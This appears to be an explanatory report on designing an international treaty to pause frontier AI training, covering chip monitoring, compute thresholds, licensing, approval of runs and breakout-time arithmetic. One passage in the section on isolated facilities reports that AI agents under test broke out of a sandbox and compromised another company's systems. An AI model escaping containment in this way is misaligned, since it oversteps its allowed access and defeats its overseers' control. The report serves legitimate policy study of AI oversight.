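# Policy instruments for an international AI pause treaty: monitoring, compute consolidation and training regimes

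## What a pause treaty would limit, and why most plans go through chips

A pause treaty is an agreement between states to stop or cap the training of more capable AI models for a period. No such treaty exists, but several groups of researchers have written proposals, most of which would limit training by controlling the specialised computer chips it needs. Supporters mainly fear that developers will build AI systems far more capable than people and then lose control of them. Some also hope that a pause would lower the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons or sudden mass unemployment.

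The proposals are international because a pause in one country would gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both figures are rough judgments. They propose a coalition led by the two countries, which nearly all other states would join. They acknowledge that this plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections.

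### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is behind products such as ChatGPT. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model abilities that nobody programmed by hand.

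Developers then train the same model further, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to correct results. Post-training usually takes less computing than the first training run, but it can make the model much more capable. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time someone asks the model a question.

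A model's capability depends on the chips, algorithms and data used to train it. More chips, or more time on the same chips, allow a larger model and more training. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing. In a "mixture of experts" design, for example, only part of the model is used for each word.

A pause treaty would limit training, including post-training, while most people could keep using existing models. The same chips can both train and run models, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a building still has to find out whether they are being used for training.

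### Counting computing

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

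Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so at full speed the run would come to:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s = 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Real runs fall short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. At half speed, the total is about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster in the example would need a little over nine days for a run of that size.

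A thousand chips would reach the same total as the 10,000, but in 1,000 days. A limit on the number of chips in one place therefore slows a forbidden training run but does not prevent it. This is one reason treaty drafters have to choose whether a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a rule applies, should refer to total FLOP, FLOP/s or both. They also have to specify the numerical precision, because a chip such as the H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

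### Why chips, and what chip control leaves out

Anyone who has data or algorithms can copy them at almost no cost and send them abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped, installed and powered, and inspectors can count them.

AI chips are also typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than consumer processors, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a halt. An H100 chip cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs the cooling and power of a data centre, so rules about such chips would hardly affect people who own laptops. The same page says the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, which have to run for months to train one of the most powerful models. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American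 home. Very few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

That page describes its proposals as first drafts that should not be treated as authoritative. In its view, states could find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips, but better algorithms reduce the number needed.

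The largest gap in chip control is that researchers could learn to train stronger models even if a treaty held the number of chips constant. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on certain kinds of AI research, which inspectors would check through interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a rule about data centers. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the people able to improve frontier algorithms number in the hundreds or low thousands, which would make the task manageable, but acknowledges that a conservative count could be far higher, given the world's tens of millions of software engineers.

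Controls on large clusters also leave a gap for finished models. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, and these controls cannot recover copies of the weights once they have spread. Some post-training runs may also be small enough to stay under a threshold that would catch the original run. Nobody plans to track consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break a treaty with these other chips.

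### Three tasks for any treaty of this kind

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published their paper in July 2026. They start from the principle that wherever someone has enough computing power to break the agreement, that computing power must be under control, and they derive three tasks from it.

1. Keep monitored chips from breaking the rules. The treaty succeeds here if no data centre under monitoring carries out a forbidden training run.
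2. Bring new chips under monitoring. Every chip that leaves a factory, and that could contribute to a violation, has to end up in a monitored site.
3. Find existing chips that are hidden. Most owners would declare their chips when the treaty began, so this task concerns the remainder: sites above the threshold that nobody declared.

The tasks affect one another. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can no longer grow and the search for it can be finished in the treaty's first years, but if new chips leak, the search has to continue indefinitely. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not find a cluster that its owner never declared.

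Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight existing proposals by task. They found fifteen kinds of measure for the first task, eleven for the second and eight for the third, and concluded that designers have given most attention to sites already under control. These counts are a rough guide, because they depend on how the measures are grouped and don't reflect how well each proposal develops them. Satellite surveillance, which serves the third task, appears in six of the eight proposals. More importantly, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring inside known sites and tracking chips from the factory still work as training becomes cheaper and the threshold falls. But finding hidden sites gets harder and at some point becomes infeasible, because a small data centre looks like any other building and there are many more buildings to check.

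Any of these tasks can call for verification, enforcement or both. Verification gives one party confidence that another is keeping the rules, for example through a tamper-proof camera in a data centre. Enforcement prevents violations or responds to them. It includes cutting the power to the building, as well as the measures Scher and colleagues provide for: sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disruption of a forbidden project. A lock inside a chip can enforce a limit without anybody watching, although the other side would still want proof that the lock works. The distinction matters more between states than within one. A government can close down a company that it catches breaking the rules, but if inspectors catch a great power, the remaining parties have to decide what they are willing to do about it.

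### The political position

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a related letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. IFP, a think tank in Washington, objected that the letter lacked specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.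 The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, and that Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Its signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of the US government's security agreements with companies, points out that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a binding text, because no one could show that a company had broken such a promise.

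The main step between governments came on 25 September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed this from the Chinese side. Little of substance had followed by late November. On 10 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, spoke of technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Trump told reporters that they would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*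 (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. That understanding is in no written statement from the talks, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and it concerns the use of AI in war, not the training of models. The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. None of these announcements limits training or provides for inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A smaller step may be feasible. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, so that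 the tools exist if the two governments later want them.

### The available evidence

No pause treaty is in force, so there is no record of how often states comply with one or how quickly others catch violations, and the evidence has to come from other sources. Draft treaties set out possible rules. Researchers have estimated how much computing someone could still use while evading a given rule. Analysts have located real data centres from satellite images, permits and power use, though mostly ones that their owners were not trying to hide. Chip makers and their customers keep production and sales records for business reasons. Engineers have designed inspection procedures and chip locks, some of which exist as prototypes. Only arms-control history includes cases of rival states inspecting each other, and those inspectors were looking for missiles, nuclear material or chemical weapons.

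Most of this evidence concerns whether a measure could work, and much less concerns whether states would accept it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they say the political will to do so does not yet exist.

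## The rules in draft treaties, from registration to a ban on training

A treaty's restrictions on training can range from requiring developers to report large runs to banning those runs. Between these, drafters have proposed licences, approval of each run by inspectors, and limiting the most advanced training to special facilities. Most drafts combine several of these rules and use compute thresholds to decide which one applies to a given run.

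Four drafts set numerical thresholds. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed one, a treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would halt training above a threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, 2023, revised 2025) combines caps on computing with rules that depend on what a model can do. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would license large training runs and reserve frontier development for one international body.

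A reader can work out from drafts like these which training runs the rules cover, who may refuse a run, and whether the definitions are consistent, but the drafts contain no evidence on whether states would comply. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

### Registration

A registration rule requires a developer to tell an authority about a training run or a cluster of chips. The authority cannot refuse permission, so registration by itself prevents nothing. It does give the authority a list of runs to check, and it makes an undeclared run an offence even if it would have been legal when declared.

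The appendixes to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* propose starting with registration in the United States. Companies would have about a year to enter every run they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in a federal agency's database. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, imposed a weaker version of this duty, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At first, companies would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, their chips would produce cryptographically signed totals, which would be much harder to falsify. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would eventually receive the same figures.

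The idea is older than these drafts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites Gillian Hadfield and colleagues among the early supporters of a compute threshold. They called in July 2023 for a national registry of large AI models.

For governments, advance notice is the equivalent of registration. The *Summary* of the Scher agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches a gradual path to the full treaty. Early on, before either had accepted a limit, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs. Under the full treaty, states would also register hardware. Within 120 days, each would hand over a list of its chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days.

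A weakness of registration is that the duty to register a run depends on a forecast of how much compute it will use. A developer who expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but trains a little longer than planned crosses Aguirre's threshold during an unregistered run. Signed compute totals would reveal this afterwards, but good-faith estimates might not.

### Licensing and accreditation

Under a licensing rule, the authority can refuse to let a developer proceed. Aguirre proposes that a regulator license the development and deployment of AI systems on the basis of independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause major harm. Developers of weak systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the strongest systems would have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development began.

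Keep the Future Human sets requirements in tiers, based on whether a model is autonomous, general and intelligent. An autonomous model can carry out tasks that have many steps with little human oversight. A general model can do a wide range of things, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and an intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. Under these definitions, GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor intelligent. A developer training a model with any two of these properties must register the run with its national authority. If the model will have all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Deployment has its own requirements, which for a model with all three properties include an off-switch that nobody can remove.

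Such tiers are hard to apply because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A developer might register a run in good faith and end up with a model that should have had prior approval. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by capability, but they use computing power as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

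*A Narrow Path* relies on licences too. National regulators could revoke them permanently and shut down training runs or whole projects. The plan also includes an "Application License", which according to Koopmanschap and Barten applies to any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however little computing it takes. This would cover small post-training runs that fall below a FLOP threshold, although the regulator would have to detect them. The plan assumes that regulators will be adequately independent of political decision-making. That is doubtful in China, where the Communist Party controls state agencies, and the United States would have to trust the Chinese regulator's licences.

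A licence can cover an AI system, the organisation that builds it or the site where it is trained. The drafts license systems more often than they require accreditation, which is official approval of a developer or site as fit for a class of training. Scher and colleagues come close to accrediting sites, because they would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a facility that the state has declared and opened to inspection, but they propose no equivalent for developers. In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that an international consortium certify the reviewers who check AI development above a "danger threshold", rather than the developers themselves.

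*A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose requiring companies that sell or rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, much as banks do. The companies could turn away a buyer who fails the check.

Licensing keeps out developers who are careless or whom the authority does not trust. It is not a pause, because a licensed company can keep building stronger models as long as the regulator accepts its safety cases. In the United States, it would also need a legal basis other than the current executive order on frontier AI, signed in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

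### Approval of each run

Under a stricter rule, developers need permission before every large training run, even if they have a good record. Koopmanschap and Barten found some form of approval before training in four of the eight proposals they compared, including those by Scher, Aguirre and Miotti and their colleagues. Aguirre would leave the decision to the developer's own government, while Scher and colleagues would also give the rival government a say.

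Their procedure applies to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and works as follows.

1. Before the run starts, the state where it will take place reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. The report contains all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. Agency staff examine this material at the site or through a secure channel. The site logs their access, and safeguards prevent them from copying the data. If they get too little access, the agency can refuse the run. It also settles in advance which small changes the developer may make during training.
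3. American and Chinese inspectors, who have to be physically present at the site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries must give written approval before training begins, and either can withhold it or ask for modifications. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away with them.
4. During training the agency can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It can also ask for the finished model.
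5. If the monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue.

If a state discovers an undeclared training run, it must stop the run and report it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

The approved list, called the AI Technique Whitelist, would help detect forbidden research. A new training method in the code would suggest that somebody had been developing one despite the treaty's research ban. The list would also limit legal runs to methods the agency already knows, so the resulting models should improve slowly.

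Under this procedure, the agency, the United States and China can each refuse a training run. A French company's run would need American and Chinese consent, while the French government would report the run but have no vote on it. Article IV, which sets out the procedure, gives the inspectors no deadline and does not limit their grounds for refusal. The United States or China could therefore hold up a competitor's commercial model for reasons unrelated to safety. The other could retaliate in kind, which might discourage the practice or might halt all medium-sized training. Inspectors would also see foreign companies' training code and could remember useful methods, despite the rule against removing storage devices.

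The agency's Director-General may authorise exemptions from this procedure, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that he or she considers safe. An exempt run can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision, and the agency can presume approval for one between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. Article IV leaves open how to tell a narrow medical model from a general model trained on a lot of medical text. The draft leaves many such details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

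### Isolated and jointly run facilities

A treaty could also forbid the most advanced training everywhere except in one or a few special facilities. These could be isolated from outside networks, run jointly by several states, or both.

In *Taking Control*, Miotti and Wasil proposed joint operation through the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.) Only this consortium, which they describe as "highly secure and safety-focused", could continue research that was prohibited for everyone else. *A Narrow Path* assigns a similar role to a body called GUARD. Aguirre describes that plan as more centralised than his own, with categorical prohibitions where he would use graduated ones. He endorses it but expects it to take even more political will and coordination.

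Under such a rule, companies and national laboratories would have to stop frontier work or hand it over, and the consortium's members would decide what it trains. The rule would end the race between developers if nobody cheats. The consortium could still build something dangerous, and its members would have to agree on who controls the result. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, whoever builds them. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later.

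Support for air-gapping, which means cutting a site's computers off from all outside networks, is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten drew fifteen kinds of measure for monitored sites from the eight proposals, and air-gapping is not among them, though categories that broad could miss a passing mention. Aguirre's top tiers require cybersecurity but no air gap. Scher and colleagues would allow the agency to limit the bandwidth between a data centre's chips and its network, but they expect owners who have to move their chips to a monitored site to keep using them remotely, which an air gap would prevent.

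An air gap would make it harder to steal a model's weights, and harder for a model in training to reach the outside world. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox relies on software to contain a program, while an air gap removes the connection altogether. But an air gap would also prevent remote monitoring equipment from sending data to foreign governments, so inspectors would have to be at the site or collect the records in person.

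### A ban above a threshold

The strictest rule in each of the four drafts is a prohibition. The table gives the drafts' thresholds. The figures for *A Narrow Path* follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the conversions use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one H100-equivalent.

| Draft | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Speed at which oversight begins | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
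| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none set | none set | none set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100-equivalents | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100-equivalents |

Two of these entries don't fully match the proposals they summarize. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as the amount above which Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their discussion of thresholds, give that figure as an example of an initial ceiling from other regulatory proposals, where crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. They probably did intend a ban, since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and a ban fits the purpose of a pause button. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's rule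 above 10²⁵ FLOP as licensing, but Aguirre's appendix requires only registration at that level. Whether a model needs prior approval in his scheme depends on its capabilities.

The speed figures also limit different things. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site. Aguirre would limit how fast a finished model may run to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because he considers a very capable model more dangerous when it works much faster than people can follow.

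The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because the proposals have different aims. No developer had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre chose that cap, so it would have stopped future growth without affecting any existing type of model. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold below the frontier, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by mid-2025, and the ban would make new ones illegal. People could keep using the old ones, since copies of many are public, but could not modify them substantially.

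Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires each state to refrain from training runs above the limits and to prevent anyone in its territory from carrying them out. Under another clause, AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so other states would not have to prove what a violator was trying to build before they responded. Aguirre gives an example of how a ban could begin without a treaty. The US government would ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would then urge other countries to do the same, and could lift its own pause if they refused.

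Any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, so the drafts also specify who may change it. Under the Scher agreement, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Aguirre would have an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could provide strong enough guarantees of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests. If a new model matched an older one while using less computing power, the panel would know that the threshold had become too high.

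The idea of a worldwide cap on computing for AI dates back at least to 2023, when Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. *Taking Control*, from the same period, combined such a moratorium with the exception for MAGIC. Later drafts kept the cap and added inspections, chip controls and procedures that could make it enforceable.

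### Three runs under the four drafts

Suppose three companies each want to train a new general-purpose language model from scratch. The first plans to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The second plans to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights. The third plans to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times as much as the second. Under the rules on total training compute alone, the results would be as follows:

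| Run | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | US and Chinese approval | below the threshold | below the threshold | below the threshold |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | banned | below the threshold | below the threshold | below the threshold |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | banned | banned | licence | registration |

The other rules change several of these results. In *A Narrow Path*, oversight also begins at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If that figure applies to the cluster that does the training, a company that stayed just below it would need, for the second run:

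5 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s = 5 × 10⁷ s, or about 19 months

At a more realistic half speed, the run would take over three years. A company that wanted its model sooner would need a larger cluster, which would bring it under the regulator. A licence would permit the third run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but at the speed cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that run too would take at least 19 months. For a company in a competitive market, the speed cap could therefore be a tighter limit than the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

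Under Aguirre's scheme, the requirements depend on what the companies expect their models to do. If the second company expects its model to be general and as good as human experts, it has to register the run even though the run is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If it also expects the model to act on its own over many steps, it needs prior approval from its government. The same test applies to the third run, so registration is the minimum requirement for that run.

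Scher and colleagues would also set a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, which would include improving a model from before the treaty. If the first company spent its 5 × 10²³ FLOP this way, the run would be illegal, even though inspectors could have approved a run of that size for a new model.

Neither the definitions in Article II nor the training rules in Article IV specify whether that rule's limit applies to each post-training run or to successive runs on the same model combined. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP total 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the limit, yet each is too small to need permission. Inspectors watching the chips might notice the pattern, but a developer could claim that every run was legal.

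Aguirre's method of counting computing would close this gap. He adds up all the computing that contributed to a model: its original training, every later round of training, the preparation of data, and the training of any other model whose output served as training material. Suppose a company uses its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP on the smaller model. Aguirre would assign the smaller model a little over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because he includes its teacher's total. This matches the risk better, since a distilled model can be nearly as capable as its teacher with far less computing spent on it directly. But the total is much harder to verify, because inspectors would need a reliable history of every model and data set involved, whereas counting the FLOP in a single run requires only the records of one data centre.

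### Stopping and restarting a run

Refusing permission is simpler than stopping something that has already started. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure. None of the forty fully specifies how the parties should coordinate an interruption, what evidence they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

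These instruments mostly concern AI systems in use. A training run should be easier to stop, since it normally takes place in data centres with a known operator. But treaty drafters face the same legal questions and can find few answers in national law.

Perez also looked at how often anyone stops a harmful system. He had two language models from different companies independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, following rules he had fixed beforehand. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it, while for physical harms and for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, it was mostly the technical means. The data cover only reported incidents, so the true share may be different.

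In June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. The case concerned the use of finished models and a government's power over a domestic company. Perez notes that nobody has published the directive or stated its legal basis, and Anthropic disputed the need for it.

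The Scher agreement answers more of Perez's questions than most existing law does. The Coalition Technical Body may order a pause and decides when the run may resume. The trigger is "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the text does not define further. The power to order a pause also conflicts with Article III, which gives the United States and China each a veto over the agency's decisions, with no exception for pause orders. Read literally, Article III would let the American government cancel an order against an American run even after American and Chinese inspectors had approved the order, and China could do the same for a Chinese run. The rival country could then open a dispute, but the run could continue during the five days the other side would have to respond.

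## Calculations of how much computing to allow

The numerical limits in a draft treaty depend on one another. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP achieves little if people can reach that total unobserved on chips they may legally keep. The training limit therefore determines how large an unmonitored cluster the treaty can allow, and both limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Most published calculations come from MIRI, which favours a halt, but anyone can redo them with other assumptions.

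### How long a run takes

The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its full speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table gives the time this cluster would need for runs of different sizes. Using 8-bit numbers halves the time.

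| Size of run | Why it matters | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | approval and monitoring begin | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | limit for post-training | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | limit for all training | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | a recent frontier run | 1,980 years | 990 years |

The three limits come from Scher and colleagues, who work with 8-bit numbers and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not lower the official total by switching to shorter numbers.

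These times are the main reason Scher and colleagues cap clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. The owner of such a cluster could reach the monitoring threshold in a week or two, which they accept because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. Reaching the banned level would take years. The cap also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. They expect even this cap to be challenging to enforce, and a lower one would be harder, but they would let the treaty's technical agency reduce it to eight if necessary.

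The cap is much less effective at enforcing the post-training limit. A company could train an existing model for more than 10²³ further FLOP in under five months, on a cluster that no inspector visits. This would be illegal, but the treaty's enforcers would need a whistleblower or some other source to discover it.

A common objection is that 16 chips is far too low. A frontier run would take nearly 2,000 years on such a cluster, much longer than any pause, and existing frontier models have not caused a catastrophe. Suppose instead that negotiators want a frontier run to take about 50 years on the largest unmonitored cluster, and that they assume algorithms ten times better than today's. The run would then need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap could be 64 chips:

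5 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (64 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5) = 1.6 × 10⁹ s, or about 50 years

But Scher and colleagues want to prevent much smaller runs. Sixty-four chips would reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in one year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers, and would pass the post-training limit in five weeks or less. The allowance for better algorithms might also last only a couple of years. People who disagree about how many chips to allow therefore mostly disagree about which models are dangerous. Someone who considers a run of 10²⁵ FLOP harmless has good reason to reject a cap of 16 chips.

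### How better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by the same factor every year, the time until a smaller run is enough is:

years = log(FLOP needed now ÷ FLOP needed later) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now, the compute required has to fall 500-fold before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can match it. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s could train the same model within a year, using 16-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation.

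| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The lowest and highest rates come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which cites three papers published between 2024 and 2026 with estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Scher and colleagues used the 3× estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. The rates of 6× and 16× are illustrative values in between. Across this range, a fixed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP might keep today's frontier capabilities out of reach of new legal training runs for anywhere from eighteen months to almost six years.

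The formula also assumes that progress is smooth, and it hasn't always been. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at 3× a year. An agency would have time to adjust its thresholds to a steady trend, but it might get little warning of another invention with as large an effect.

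Other errors would make the estimated erosion too high. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. An improvement that saves a lot of computing at 10²⁶ FLOP may save less at 10²⁴, so rates measured on large models may overstate the erosion. The historical rates also come from years in which companies could do any research they liked and test it on ever larger clusters, and a treaty would change both conditions.

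### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after starting to break the treaty. The other parties have to detect the violation, agree on what it is and respond within that time. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state has five days to answer a concern raised by another state. If the United States and China then agree on a short-notice "challenge inspection", the state must open the site within 24 hours.

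Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and starts training. At half their peak speed, the chips perform 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The run takes about 230 days if a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP, or 23 days if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough.

A higher threshold would leave less time to respond, because a violator would start from a stronger legal model. Stronger models can help with the research and engineering for their successors, so the last stretch before a dangerous capability may go faster than earlier ones. A strong model might also need only post-training to become dangerous, and the 100,000 chips in the example could do 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training in under six hours. The saving in computing matters less. Even if the government could continue training a legal model of 10²⁶ FLOP until it reached 10²⁷, it would avoid only a tenth of the work.

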